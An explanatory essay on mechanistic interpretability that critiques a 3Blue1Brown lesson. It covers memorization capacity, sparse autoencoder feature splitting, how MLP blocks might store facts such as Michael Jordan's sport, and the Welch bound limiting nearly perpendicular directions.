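In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much trained models store. They trained models on biographies of invented people so they could calculate how many bits of information the facts contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact came up 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it came up 100 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits didn't reduce storage, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models without any MLP layers also stored close to 2 bits per parameter, so this kind of storage doesn't depend on MLP neurons.

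Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can only memorize them. Their models stored 3.5 bits per parameter on average at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision raised capacity by only about 9%. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes these two studies as a range of 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits for another family of transformers, so the figure depends on the model and its training.

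These measurements support Bricken's word "underparameterized". Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 training tokens.

They also make it unlikely that features outnumber parameters, since each feature would have to take up less than a few bits. If a new feature combines two of 100,000 existing ones, specifying which two takes about 32 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the GPT-3 block above could store about 75 million such combinations, which is 1,500 times its number of neurons but only a sixteenth of its number of weights. This estimate is rough because the measurements are for facts in whole models, not features in one block.

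In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that a transformer's storage capacity grows only in proportion to its parameter count. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts in the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the narrowest model that could memorize them all. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the required width grew only logarithmically. They attribute earlier studies' worse results to short training and too little tuning.

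However, Basareh and colleagues count the embedding table separately. The table holds a vector for every entity and relation, and in their experiments it grows with the number of facts. The counting argument applies to all the parameters, so with enough facts most of the information must be in the table. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, so its table can't grow to hold new facts. Their result is therefore better evidence about dimensions than about parameters.

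### What is a feature?

In the second stretch, Patel asks whether the feature is the basic unit of what happens in a model, and what the alternative would be. The question feels "almost too slippery" to Bricken, who struggles to think of an alternative because he is so used to thinking in features. He mentions older theories that describe a mind as a system of inputs and outputs with no internal states, but thinks any internal part of such a system could be called a state.

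Patel asks what a feature is. Bricken first calls it a direction in activation space, then a latent variable (a hidden quantity) with causal influence over the system. Finally he admits, "It's a feature if you call it a feature, it's tautological." Douglas adds a simplified picture in which a feature is either on or off, similar to how neuroscientists talk about a neuron firing.

Bricken's first two answers describe different things. Calling a feature a direction doesn't rule anything out, because activation space has infinitely many directions. Requiring causal influence rules out directions that no later layer reads, since they have no effect on the output. But a hidden variable could influence the output without having a single direction of its own. Together, the answers amount to a testable claim that changing the activation vector along a certain direction changes the model's behavior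 in a way that fits the feature's label.

Patel objects that birds, love, deception and holding a complicated proof in your head seem too different to all be features. Bricken replies that they are all discrete units that get their meaning from their connections to other units. He considers this description specific enough to be useful.

Patel then asks what Bricken could discover tomorrow that would show this picture to be fundamentally wrong. Bricken says it would count against the picture if the features were not predictive or only grouped similar data together, or if strongly activating a feature for marriage did not change the output accordingly. His last example is a dense manifold, a continuous surface on which every point means something, so there are no separate features to label. He considers this plausible for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, on which his team had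 tried some experiments but had not looked very hard.

His team already had some evidence on the other points. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), the doctoral thesis that reprints the 2023 paper, includes a version of the marriage test in which holding the feature for Arabic script at a high value made the model write Arabic.

The team also compared two transformers trained from different random starting points. For each feature in one, they found the feature in the other that was active on the most similar text. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so the features are not accidents of one training run. But both models learned from the same data, so one would expect similar results even if the features were only groups of similar text. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really made of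 features or whether features are just a convenient description.

### Feature splitting

Bricken himself raises another difficulty: the number of features researchers find depends on how many the sparse autoencoder has room to learn. For the same language model, a small autoencoder learns a feature for birds, while a larger one learns separate features for ravens, eagles and sparrows.

*Towards Monosemanticity* uses base64, a way of writing binary data as text, as its example. An autoencoder with 512 entries in its dictionary (its list of directions) had one feature for base64. With 4,096 entries it had three, and with 16,384 it had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

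This last case suggests that larger dictionaries can reveal something real about the model. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", and that related features have similar directions. If so, a small dictionary summarizes each group of related features and a larger one shows its members, so choosing the right size matters less. But the features did not form a neat tree, because some from a smaller dictionary merged as well as split. The discussion Bricken reprinted also considers that features may form continuous families, in which case there may be no correct number of them.

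Splitting can also come from the autoencoder itself. Suppose a network represents a raven as b + r, where b and r are perpendicular directions of length 1, b for "bird" and r for what sets ravens apart. Training adds a penalty equal to the total strength of the autoencoder's active features. If the autoencoder uses b and r separately, each has strength 1 and the penalty is 2. If it learns one feature with a direction of length 1 along b + r, that feature has strength √2 and the penalty is about 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the penalty favors the combined "raven" feature, even though the network stores "bird" separately.

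The autoencoder's "bird" feature may then stop responding to ravens, a problem that *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls feature absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that this kind of method "cannot help splitting hierarchies". If so, we learn little about how the network organizes birds by finding separate features for ravens and eagles.

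A feature that needs more than one dimension causes splitting for a different reason. If a network represents colors as points on a circle, and the autoencoder may use only one direction at a time, it needs 36 directions to get within 5 degrees of every color and 72 to get within 2.5 degrees. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that splitting is unavoidable if the autoencoder must be accurate but can use fewer directions at once than the feature has dimensions.

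But Bricken also gives a reason why a network might really use such specific features. His team found over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics would let a model make sharper predictions of the next word than it could by representing "the" and "physics" separately and adding up their effects. He expects this to explain at least some of the splitting.

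### Do different dictionaries find the same units?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Nanda, tested this directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a feature adds something the smaller dictionary missed, the reconstruction should improve. If it duplicates something already there, the reconstruction should get worse unless the researchers remove the existing version.

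They found both kinds. As a shortcut, they classed a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The other 879 were versions of features already in the smaller dictionary. The combined raven direction above would narrowly fall into this group, because its cosine similarity with "bird" is 0.71.

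Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but larger ones do more than add the missing features. The team also trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary to see whether those directions were combinations of simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

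These parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the large dictionary's directions. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. Still, no dictionary size they tried gave a complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task, and are unsure whether a single correct list exists.

This makes it hard to use the number of extracted features as evidence of superposition. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, while the number of features in the network remains unknown. Adler and Shavit, for example, cite the roughly twelve million features that Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of those may be separate features for ravens and eagles, which the model represents as birds with a few extra details.

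## 3Blue1Brown on how a network could store one fact

In his lesson for 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson assumes that a model has three particular features, for the first name Michael, the last name Jordan and basketball. He then works out how a single MLP block could connect them to store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. He leaves open which features a model really has. The example fills most of the first 15 minutes of the video, before the closing part on geometry.

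### The assumptions

Sanderson and Sun give each feature its own direction, labeled M, J and B here, and assume that these directions are nearly perpendicular, which they later define as 85 to 95 degrees apart. If a vector E encodes the first name Michael, its dot product with M is 1. Otherwise, the dot product is zero or negative. The same goes for J and B and their features. Sanderson says he is ignoring what a dot product above 1 would mean.

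"Michael Jordan" takes up two tokens, and an MLP block processes each token's vector separately. The lesson therefore also assumes that an earlier attention block has already passed "Michael" to the vector for "Jordan". That vector then contains both names, so it is roughly M + J.

### One neuron, step by step

The block's first matrix has one row per neuron, and the block computes each row's dot product with E. If the first row is M + J, its dot product with E is M·E + J·E, which is 2 for the full name and at most 1 for anything else. A bias of −1 lowers these values to 1 and at most 0, so after ReLU the neuron acts as an AND gate, active only if both names are present.

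The second matrix has one column per neuron. The block multiplies each column by its neuron's value and adds up the results. If the first column is B, the basketball direction, the block adds B to its output only when the first neuron is active. The model then adds the block's output to the original vector, so M + J becomes M + J + B.

| Name | M·E | J·E | Row M + J | After bias | After ReLU | Block adds |
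|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | B |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Serena Williams | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | nothing |

The last row, which is not in the lesson, shows why the block needs ReLU. The bias alone brings the values for Phelps and Alexis Jordan to zero, but without ReLU the block would subtract the basketball direction for everyone who has neither name. No choice of weights and bias can avoid this, because in a linear step the values for Michael Jordan and Serena Williams must add up to the same total as the values for the other two.

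The column can hold more than one fact. Sanderson suggests it could also include directions for the Chicago Bulls and the number 23. So the neuron stands for a person, and its column holds whatever the model associates with him.

The table treats the directions as exactly perpendicular. If M, J and a direction P for "Phelps" were instead all 85 degrees apart, each pair would have a cosine of 0.087. The dot product of the first row with M + P would then be 1.26, leaving 0.26 after the bias and ReLU, so the network would add about a quarter of the basketball direction for Michael Phelps. A bias of −1.5 would remove this false signal, and a column of 2B would restore the output for Michael Jordan to full strength. The question Sanderson set aside causes a similar problem, because a vector with "Michael" at strength 2 and no "Jordan" would activate the neuron just as Michael Jordan does.

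### The size of GPT-3's MLP blocks

Sanderson then uses the block to finish his count of GPT-3's parameters. With 12,288 dimensions and 49,152 neurons, each block has about 1.2 billion parameters, so the 96 blocks have about 116 billion, roughly two-thirds of the model's 175 billion.

These figures also show how inefficient the example is. One neuron's row, bias and column contain 24,577 parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, these could store about 49,000 bits, while specifying one sport out of a thousand takes about 10. GPT-3 also probably has too few neurons to use a separate one for each person it stores facts about, as Gurnee and colleagues argued.

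### The study behind the example

Sanderson took the example from *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of five Google DeepMind posts by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and he credits a conversation with Nanda for the lesson's layout. The team wanted to find out how a real model looks up facts in superposition. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. It was the smallest model that could do this task well. Each prompt gave a worked example about golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, which may have let in some lucky guesses.

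The Google DeepMind team looked for the parts that mattered by replacing activations with averages, or with activations from prompts about other athletes, and checking whether the model still got the sport right. They ended up with three stages.

| Stage | In the lesson | In Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Join the names | An earlier attention block, by assumption | Attention in layers 0 and 1 |
| Look up the sport | One neuron in one block | MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 |
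| Carry the sport to the end of the prompt | Left out | A few attention heads, mainly one in layer 16 |

The evidence supports Sanderson's assumptions about what goes into the lookup and what comes out. For athletes with two-token names, the team could replace the first stage with the sum of a first-name vector and a last-name vector, like the lesson's M + J, and accuracy fell only modestly. "Duncan" has different vectors as a first name and as a last name. After the lookup, a linear readout could recover the sport, as expected if basketball has a direction. When the team used this readout in place of everything from layer 16 on, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. With the lookup reduced to the MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6, accuracy was still about 85%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

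The team could not work out how the neurons in the middle step performed the lookup. That step used five blocks with about 50,000 neurons in total, about as many as a single GPT-3 block has.

### Testing the AND gate

The third post gives almost the same neuron as the lesson, "ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan - 1)". The Google DeepMind team mentioned it only as a starting point, because using one neuron per athlete involves no superposition. They tested a version in which each neuron responds to several athletes and each athlete has several neurons. For example, a neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan could have the row M + J + T + D and a bias of −1. It would be active for both players, but also for the invented names Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan. If other neurons combined other sets of athletes, these errors would mostly average out, as in Nanda's example of 50 neurons for Yudkowsky.

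This version makes predictions, and three experiments went against it.

Later blocks were using something that earlier ones had computed. When the team cut the connections between the five blocks, performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from the first. If each neuron read the names and wrote the facts directly, the blocks should have worked independently.

If a neuron recognizes Michael Jordan, it should matter equally for everything the model knows about him. The team took nine facts the model knew about him, replaced each neuron's value with its average, one neuron at a time, and compared the effects on each pair of facts. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year the NBA drafted him and the year of an Olympics he played in, perhaps because both answers are years. This is also evidence against the lesson's column, which supplies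 basketball, the Bulls and 23 all at once. However, the team worried that a model may compensate for the loss of a single neuron, which would make the results less clear.

The last experiment measured how much of the AND each neuron computes itself. For Michael Jordan, the measure is

f(Michael Jordan) − f(other Michaels) − f(other Jordans) + f(neither name)

where f is the neuron's average value on names of each kind. A linear step always gives 0. The lesson's neuron gives 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0 before ReLU and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 after it, so the neuron does the whole job. In Pythia, the neurons that fed the layer-16 attention head accounted for a median of only about 23% of the total effect in this way. Many of them were passing on an AND that earlier neurons had already computed. The team trusted this experiment less than the others because it involved many subjective choices.

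They concluded that the shared AND-gate version was "clearly false", at least in the simple form they tested.

### What the team could not explain

Their next idea, which they called "hash and lookup", was that early blocks scramble each full name into a new vector unrelated to those of similar names, and later blocks look up the sport from that vector. Scrambling helps avoid false matches. Suppose a neuron reads the plain sum of a first name and a last name, and is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Its inputs for these two names add up to the same total as its inputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so it must also be active for at least one of the invented names. Once each full name has its own vector, the neuron no longer has to be active for either invented name.

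The early blocks did break up the sum. By the team's measure, most blocks went 60–70% of the way to removing its structure completely, compared with 20–40% for blocks with randomly shuffled weights. But pure scrambling would treat known and unknown names alike, whereas the blocks produced larger outputs for known ones. It would also hide the sport until the lookup began, but in Pythia the sport became gradually easier to read across layers. The team thought a mixed version might be true but found it extremely hard to test.

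They did find one neuron with a fairly clear role. It was more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and the model's error on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284 when they replaced the neuron's value with its average. The most interpretable neuron they reported therefore represented a sport rather than an individual athlete. It was probably still polysemantic, since it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links".

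In the fourth post, the Google DeepMind team argues that a full explanation may not exist. If nothing about a name predicts the sport, the model can only memorize the pairs, and there are no meaningful intermediate steps to find. A neuron might have the value 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and so on, and that list would be the only description of what it does. An athlete's last name alone does give some information about the sport, so the pairs are not completely arbitrary. But the argument would explain why months of work on the neurons produced so little.

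Sanderson tells viewers early on that nobody fully understands how models store facts, and he reports the team's broad conclusion that facts seem to be stored in the MLP blocks. He does not mention that the team had tested and rejected a more realistic version of the neuron he describes.

### MLP blocks as key-value memories

The lesson reads the first matrix by rows and the second by columns. This view is older than the DeepMind study. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called the rows keys and the columns values. Leaving out biases, the block's output is

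ReLU(x·k₁)v₁ + ReLU(x·k₂)v₂ + …

with one term per neuron. In the lesson, k₁ is M + J and v₁ is B.

The formula is exact for any such block, whether or not its keys and values mean anything. Geva and colleagues looked for meaning in the keys and values of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys, and for each one an annotator looked for patterns in the 25 pieces of text that activated it most. Every key had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6. One key responded to text about the military that ended in "base" or "bases". Values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word that a value promoted most matched the next word in its key's top example up to 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times better than chance, but much too low to link a key reliably to a fact.

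The model also combines many memories at once. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value. The answer usually came from the sum of many values, rather than from one neuron as in the lesson's block.

More recent theory covers both kinds of storage. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that an MLP can recall every fact in a set if it has three neurons for each possible pair of subject and answer, a design close to Sanderson's. For 1,500 athletes and three sports, that is 13,500 neurons. *MLPs are Hebbians* gives a much smaller design that works inside a transformer and needs 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than earlier designs for the same number of facts. Like the lesson, both proofs concern what a network could do.

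### Newer evidence on where facts sit

The best evidence for something like Sanderson's neuron comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. When the team reversed the sign of the Barack Obama neuron and tripled its size, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump barely changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

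They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving X the average vector for all the entities, and switching on the single neuron for that entity. The right answer was then among the model's top five guesses 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron. The same neuron usually responded to misspellings of a name and, in the examples they tested, to acronyms and the name in other languages.

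This is striking support for the idea of one neuron per person, but it has limits. The effects were weaker in the other six models, the entities were all popular, and the team chose the best strength for each neuron separately. Their method also doesn't penalize a neuron for responding to other things. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, for example, share a neuron. Yona and colleagues think these neurons identify the entity and give access to facts stored elsewhere, whereas Sanderson's neuron also supplies the facts.

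Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that fact retrieval is more scattered. They looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process a name before the model could answer a question about it. This set averaged about six steps in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the starting vector, and its layers were often not adjacent. In about 80% of cases, a second set of layers could do the same job. They call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". However, they don't know whether the second set plays any part in normal use, so it may matter only when researchers interfere with the model.

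The two results are compatible, because a model could recognize Obama mainly through a single neuron even if it needs several more layers to produce his birthplace. The lesson puts both steps in one neuron, and the evidence for that is weak.

### The order of teaching

Within the first five minutes, Sanderson says that a block could store a fact this way "at least in principle" and calls the example a toy. But he spends about ten minutes building it and doesn't ask whether real models work like this until 17:05. He then says that individual neurons very rarely represent a single clean feature like Michael Jordan, and introduces superposition as a possible reason.

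Starting with one neuron is a good way to teach the arithmetic because viewers can check every number. It would be much harder to follow 50 neurons that each contribute a little. As Sanderson and Sun point out, what viewers learn about rows and columns is true of any MLP block.

The lesson's main weakness is that it never returns to Michael Jordan after the correction. Viewers see the rare arrangement in detail but get only a general description of the common one. Repeating the example with DeepMind's neuron for two athletes would have shown how sharing causes errors and why a fact then needs several neurons. It would also have connected ReLU to superposition, a link the closing part doesn't mention. In the Jordan example, the bias and ReLU remove the false signal from Michael Phelps, and the toy model controls interference in the same way.

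*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026), a philosophy paper that recommends the video as an introduction, follows the same order. It explains recall with a single Michael Jordan neuron and leaves superposition to the notes and a later caveat. Beckmann argues there that superposition doesn't undermine the mechanism, because a matrix can link one direction to another just as it links one neuron to another. This is right for the second matrix, which turns "Michael Jordan" into "basketball". But the network first has to detect Michael Jordan, and that depends on ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. Nanda's team could not work out how neurons do this together.

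## 3Blue1Brown on nearly perpendicular directions

In the last few minutes of the lesson, Sanderson moves on from the Michael Jordan example and asks how many features a space could hold. He says he didn't know the answer until he started looking into transformers.

If every feature needs a direction exactly perpendicular to all the others, a space with n dimensions has room for n features. Sanderson and Sun then relax the requirement and allow any angle between 85 and 95 degrees. This makes almost no difference in two or three dimensions but a huge difference in high dimensions, because the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They attribute this to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma.

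Sanderson concludes that a model could store far more ideas than it has dimensions. A space with ten times as many dimensions could store far more than ten times as many ideas, which he says "might partially explain" why models improve so much with size. He applies the same reasoning to neurons, suggesting that one GPT-3 block might detect many more than 50,000 features.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions does grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the video's demonstration of this was wrong. The lesson also leaves out the condition that makes the extra directions usable.

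### The demonstration

In the video, Sanderson allowed a narrower range, 89 to 91 degrees. To show that many vectors can still fit, he wrote a Python program that generated 10,000 random vectors with 100 entries each and plotted the angles between all the pairs. The angles clustered around 90 degrees. (In 100 dimensions, about 14% of random pairs fall between 89 and 91.) The program then repeatedly nudged the vectors to make them more perpendicular. At the end, Sanderson zoomed in on a plot in which every angle seemed to lie between 89 and 91 degrees.

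The written lesson includes a correction. A few pairs of vectors had ended up with dot products near 1 or −1 because the cost function (the number the program was trying to reduce) barely penalized them. These pairs were at the edges of the plot, where they could not be seen. Sanderson now thinks that 100 dimensions are not enough for such a narrow range. The correction gives the number of vectors as 100,000, which looks like a mistake for 10,000.

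*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) describes the program as minimizing the average cosine. If that average ignores the sign, the program went wrong because the average can be low even when many vectors line up. Suppose the vectors gather into 100 groups of 100, with each group lined up along one of 100 perpendicular axes. Then 99% of the pairs are exactly 90 degrees apart, and the average size of the cosine is about 0.01, compared with 0.08 for random vectors. But a network that stored its features this way could not tell apart the 100 features on the same axis. Once two vectors line up, the program also does little to separate them, because the cosine hardly changes with the angle near 0 degrees.

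### Why 10,000 vectors cannot fit

The Welch bound, which the engineer Lloyd Welch published in 1974, limits how close to perpendicular a set of vectors can be, so a better cost function would not have fixed the demonstration.

Take N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions and write all their dot products in an N × N table.

1. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, so the diagonal adds up to N. The table's eigenvalues therefore also add up to N.
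2. Because the vectors have only d dimensions, at most d of the eigenvalues differ from zero, and none is negative.
3. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squares of all the entries. This total is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, at N/d each, so it is at least N²/d.
4. The diagonal accounts for N of that total. Spreading the rest over the other N(N − 1) entries gives an average squared cosine of at least (N − d) / (d(N − 1)).

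The largest squared cosine can't be below the average. So if no cosine may exceed ε in size, ε² must be at least (N − d) / (d(N − 1)). When dε² is below 1, this rearranges to

N ≤ d(1 − ε²) / (1 − dε²)

At 89 degrees, ε is 0.0175, and the limit in 100 dimensions is 103 vectors. The corners of the 100-dimensional version of the triangle and tetrahedron from the toy model fit 101, with every pair at 90.6 degrees (a cosine of −0.01). The wider range in the written lesson would not have helped much, since the limit at 85 degrees is 412.

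With 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.0995 in absolute value, so the lines they lie on meet at an angle of 84.3 degrees or less. The optimization also had little room to reduce the average squared cosine, which is 0.01 for random vectors and can't go below 0.0099 for 10,000 vectors.

The bound also shows that "a few pairs" is an understatement. Pairs between 89 and 91 degrees contribute almost nothing to the average squared cosine, so the remaining pairs must supply nearly all of it. Since no squared cosine can exceed 1, at least 480,000 of the 50 million pairs must have been outside that range. That is slightly under 1%, few enough to overlook on a plot that shows only the middle of the distribution.

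Luisto tried to make the vectors nearly perpendicular using a cost function that grows steeply as two lines approach each other. In the best set of 8,000 vectors in 128 dimensions, the closest pair had a cosine of 0.2455, or an angle of 75.8 degrees. In 64 dimensions, the closest pair had a cosine of 0.3658, or an angle of 68.5 degrees. A correct version of Sanderson's demonstration would probably have ended with a minimum angle in the low seventies of degrees.

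### Counting random directions

The Welch bound no longer limits the number of directions once dε² reaches 1, so large numbers of them become possible. Drawing vectors at random gives a proof that they exist. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* includes a standard version of the argument.

Give each vector d entries, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d according to a coin flip. Every such vector has length 1. The dot product of two of them is the average of d independent values of 1 or −1, so it is usually close to zero. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that its size exceeds ε with a probability of at most

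2 exp(−dε²/2)

N vectors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair breaks the limit is therefore less than N² exp(−dε²/2). If N is no larger than

exp(dε²/4)

this probability is below 1, so at least one possible draw has no bad pair. A set of that size must exist.

In GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, at 85 degrees, dε² is 93.3 and the formula gives about 14 billion directions. At 89 degrees, dε² is only 3.7 and the formula gives two, far fewer than the 12,288 perpendicular directions already available. The allowed cosine is five times smaller at 89 degrees, so the exponent is 25 times smaller. The change from 89 degrees in the video to 85 on the page therefore determines whether this argument shows that GPT-3's space can hold more than 12,288 nearly perpendicular directions.

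Choosing the directions one at a time gives a better guarantee. Simon Says' *Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (2025), a blog post, describes this as shading a sphere. After picking any point, one shades everything too close to it or to the opposite point, then picks the next point from what is left. Each choice shades at most a fraction 2 exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere, so one can make at least exp(dε²/2)/2 choices before the whole sphere is shaded. This is half the square of the earlier count. The bound is better because this method discards unsuitable vectors along the way, while the first argument requires a whole random draw to succeed at once.

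| Dimensions | Random draw, 85° | One at a time, 85° | Random draw, 89° | One at a time, 89° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | no gain | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| 12,288 | 14 billion | 9 × 10^19 | no gain | no gain |
| 116,000 | 5 × 10^95 | 10^191 | no gain | 23 million |
| 250,000 | 10^206 | 10^412 | 185 million | 2 × 10^16 |

"No gain" means that the guaranteed number of directions is smaller than the number of dimensions, though more can fit. In 768 dimensions, the random draw guarantees only four directions at 85 degrees, but Luisto found 8,000 with no cosine above 0.0823 (85.3 degrees).

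### Yoder's figures

After the video came out, a viewer, Nick Yoder, sent Sanderson calculations, and Sanderson and Sun list four of his results beside the correction. According to Yoder, nothing interesting happens at 89 degrees below 250,000 dimensions, but at 85 degrees the number of vectors grows very quickly. At that angle, GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions can hold well over 40 billion vectors and probably more than 10^17, and 116,000 dimensions can hold well over 10^100 and probably more than 10^160.

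Yoder later wrote an article about this work, which readers debated in lawrenceyan's thread, *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*. One commenter pointed out that the article ignores the existing mathematics of spreading points over a sphere. The commenter also doubted a constant behind the estimates, which seemed to come from either 30,000 vectors in two dimensions or two vectors in 30,000 dimensions. Either is a poor basis for claims about 10^200 vectors. But the 85-degree figures don't depend on the constant, because choosing directions one at a time guarantees more directions than Yoder's highest estimates.

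His claim about 89 degrees is roughly right for random directions but much too pessimistic for carefully designed ones. Luisto gives the basic idea. A vector whose entries are all equal in size, whatever their signs, has a cosine of the same small size with every coordinate axis. In 12,288 dimensions this cosine is 0.009, or about 89.5 degrees. One can choose 12,288 such vectors that are perpendicular to one another, which makes 24,576 directions with the axes included. Coding theorists have gone much further with a construction based on Kerdock codes. In 4,096 dimensions, it gives 2,049 sets of 4,096 perpendicular directions, and any two directions from different sets have a cosine of exactly 1/64 in size. That makes 8.4 million directions, all between 89 and 91 degrees apart. Training is unlikely to produce anything so orderly, so the random count is probably the better guide to real networks.

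### What the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma says

Bill Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published the lemma in the 1980s. Gupta's lecture notes, *Dimension Reduction and the JL Lemma*, state that one can map any N points into k dimensions so that every squared distance between two points changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The number of dimensions needed is proportional to log N / ε² and doesn't depend on how many dimensions the points started with. The map can be as simple as multiplying by a matrix of random numbers and rescaling, and one can choose the matrix without looking at the points.

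The step from distances to directions starts with the origin and N perpendicular vectors of length 1 in N dimensions. The squared distance between any two of these vectors is 2. If the map nearly preserves this distance and each vector's distance from the origin, the angles between the vectors stay close to 90 degrees, and no cosine can exceed 2ε/(1 − ε) in absolute value. Since k only has to grow with the logarithm of N, N can grow exponentially with k.

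The lemma does imply what Sanderson says it does, but it gives weak bounds. Using the common textbook constant of 8, Luisto calculates that it guarantees only 13 directions in 768 dimensions, even with a cosine limit of about a third. The same calculation for GPT-3 at 85 degrees also gives 13, compared with 14 billion from the direct argument. The bounds are weak because the lemma has to work for every possible set of points, while this problem needs only one set of nearly perpendicular vectors.

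Elhage and colleagues took this shortcut before Sanderson, stating the exponential growth in one sentence and referring readers to the lemma. Another blog post, Longest Path Search's *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product*, objects that the lemma doesn't obviously translate into the claim about exponential growth. The two are closely related, though, because both can be proved with a random draw. The proofs work for the same reason, which is that averages of many independent values are rarely far from their mean.

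Gupta cites a 2003 result by Noga Alon, which implies that for a fixed angle the number of nearly perpendicular directions can't grow faster than exponentially with the number of dimensions. Better arrangements can raise the exponent, but only by a limited factor.

### Too many features at once

These counts all concern pairs of directions, but a network has to read one feature while several others are active, and their interference adds up. Sanderson and Sun mention tolerating "some noise" but never say that only a few features may be active at once. The written lesson uses the word "sparse" only in "sparse autoencoder", which they suggest as a search term.

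Suppose 20 features are active with strength 1, and the direction of each has the largest allowed cosine, 0.087, with the direction of an absent feature. The reading for the absent feature is then 20 × 0.087 = 1.74, well above the 1 it would have if it were the only active feature. The network therefore gets the wrong answer even though every pair of directions meets the lesson's requirement.

This is the worst case. The cosine between two random directions in 12,288 dimensions is typically about 1/√12,288 = 0.009 in size, roughly a tenth of the largest the range allows. The signs also vary, so the false signals partly cancel, and 20 of them typically add up to √20 × 0.009 = 0.04, which is easy to ignore.

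With billions of features, though, a few will be unlucky. Suppose a network uses 14 billion random directions and counts a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5. With 20 features active, the largest false reading on a typical input would be about 0.26, so the network would make no mistakes. At about 75 active features, some absent feature would begin to cross the line. With only a million features in total, this would happen at about 135. (These estimates treat the false signals as normally distributed and unrelated to one another. Features that tend to occur together and also have similar directions would cause trouble sooner.)

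The number is much smaller if the network has to be right for every possible combination of active features. With k features active at strength 1, the reading for an absent feature could be as high as 0.087k, and the reading for a present one could be as low as 1 − 0.087(k − 1). These ranges don't overlap only when k is 6 or less, so the 85-degree limit alone guarantees correct readings for up to six active features at a time, however many the network stores.

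### How many features a network can read

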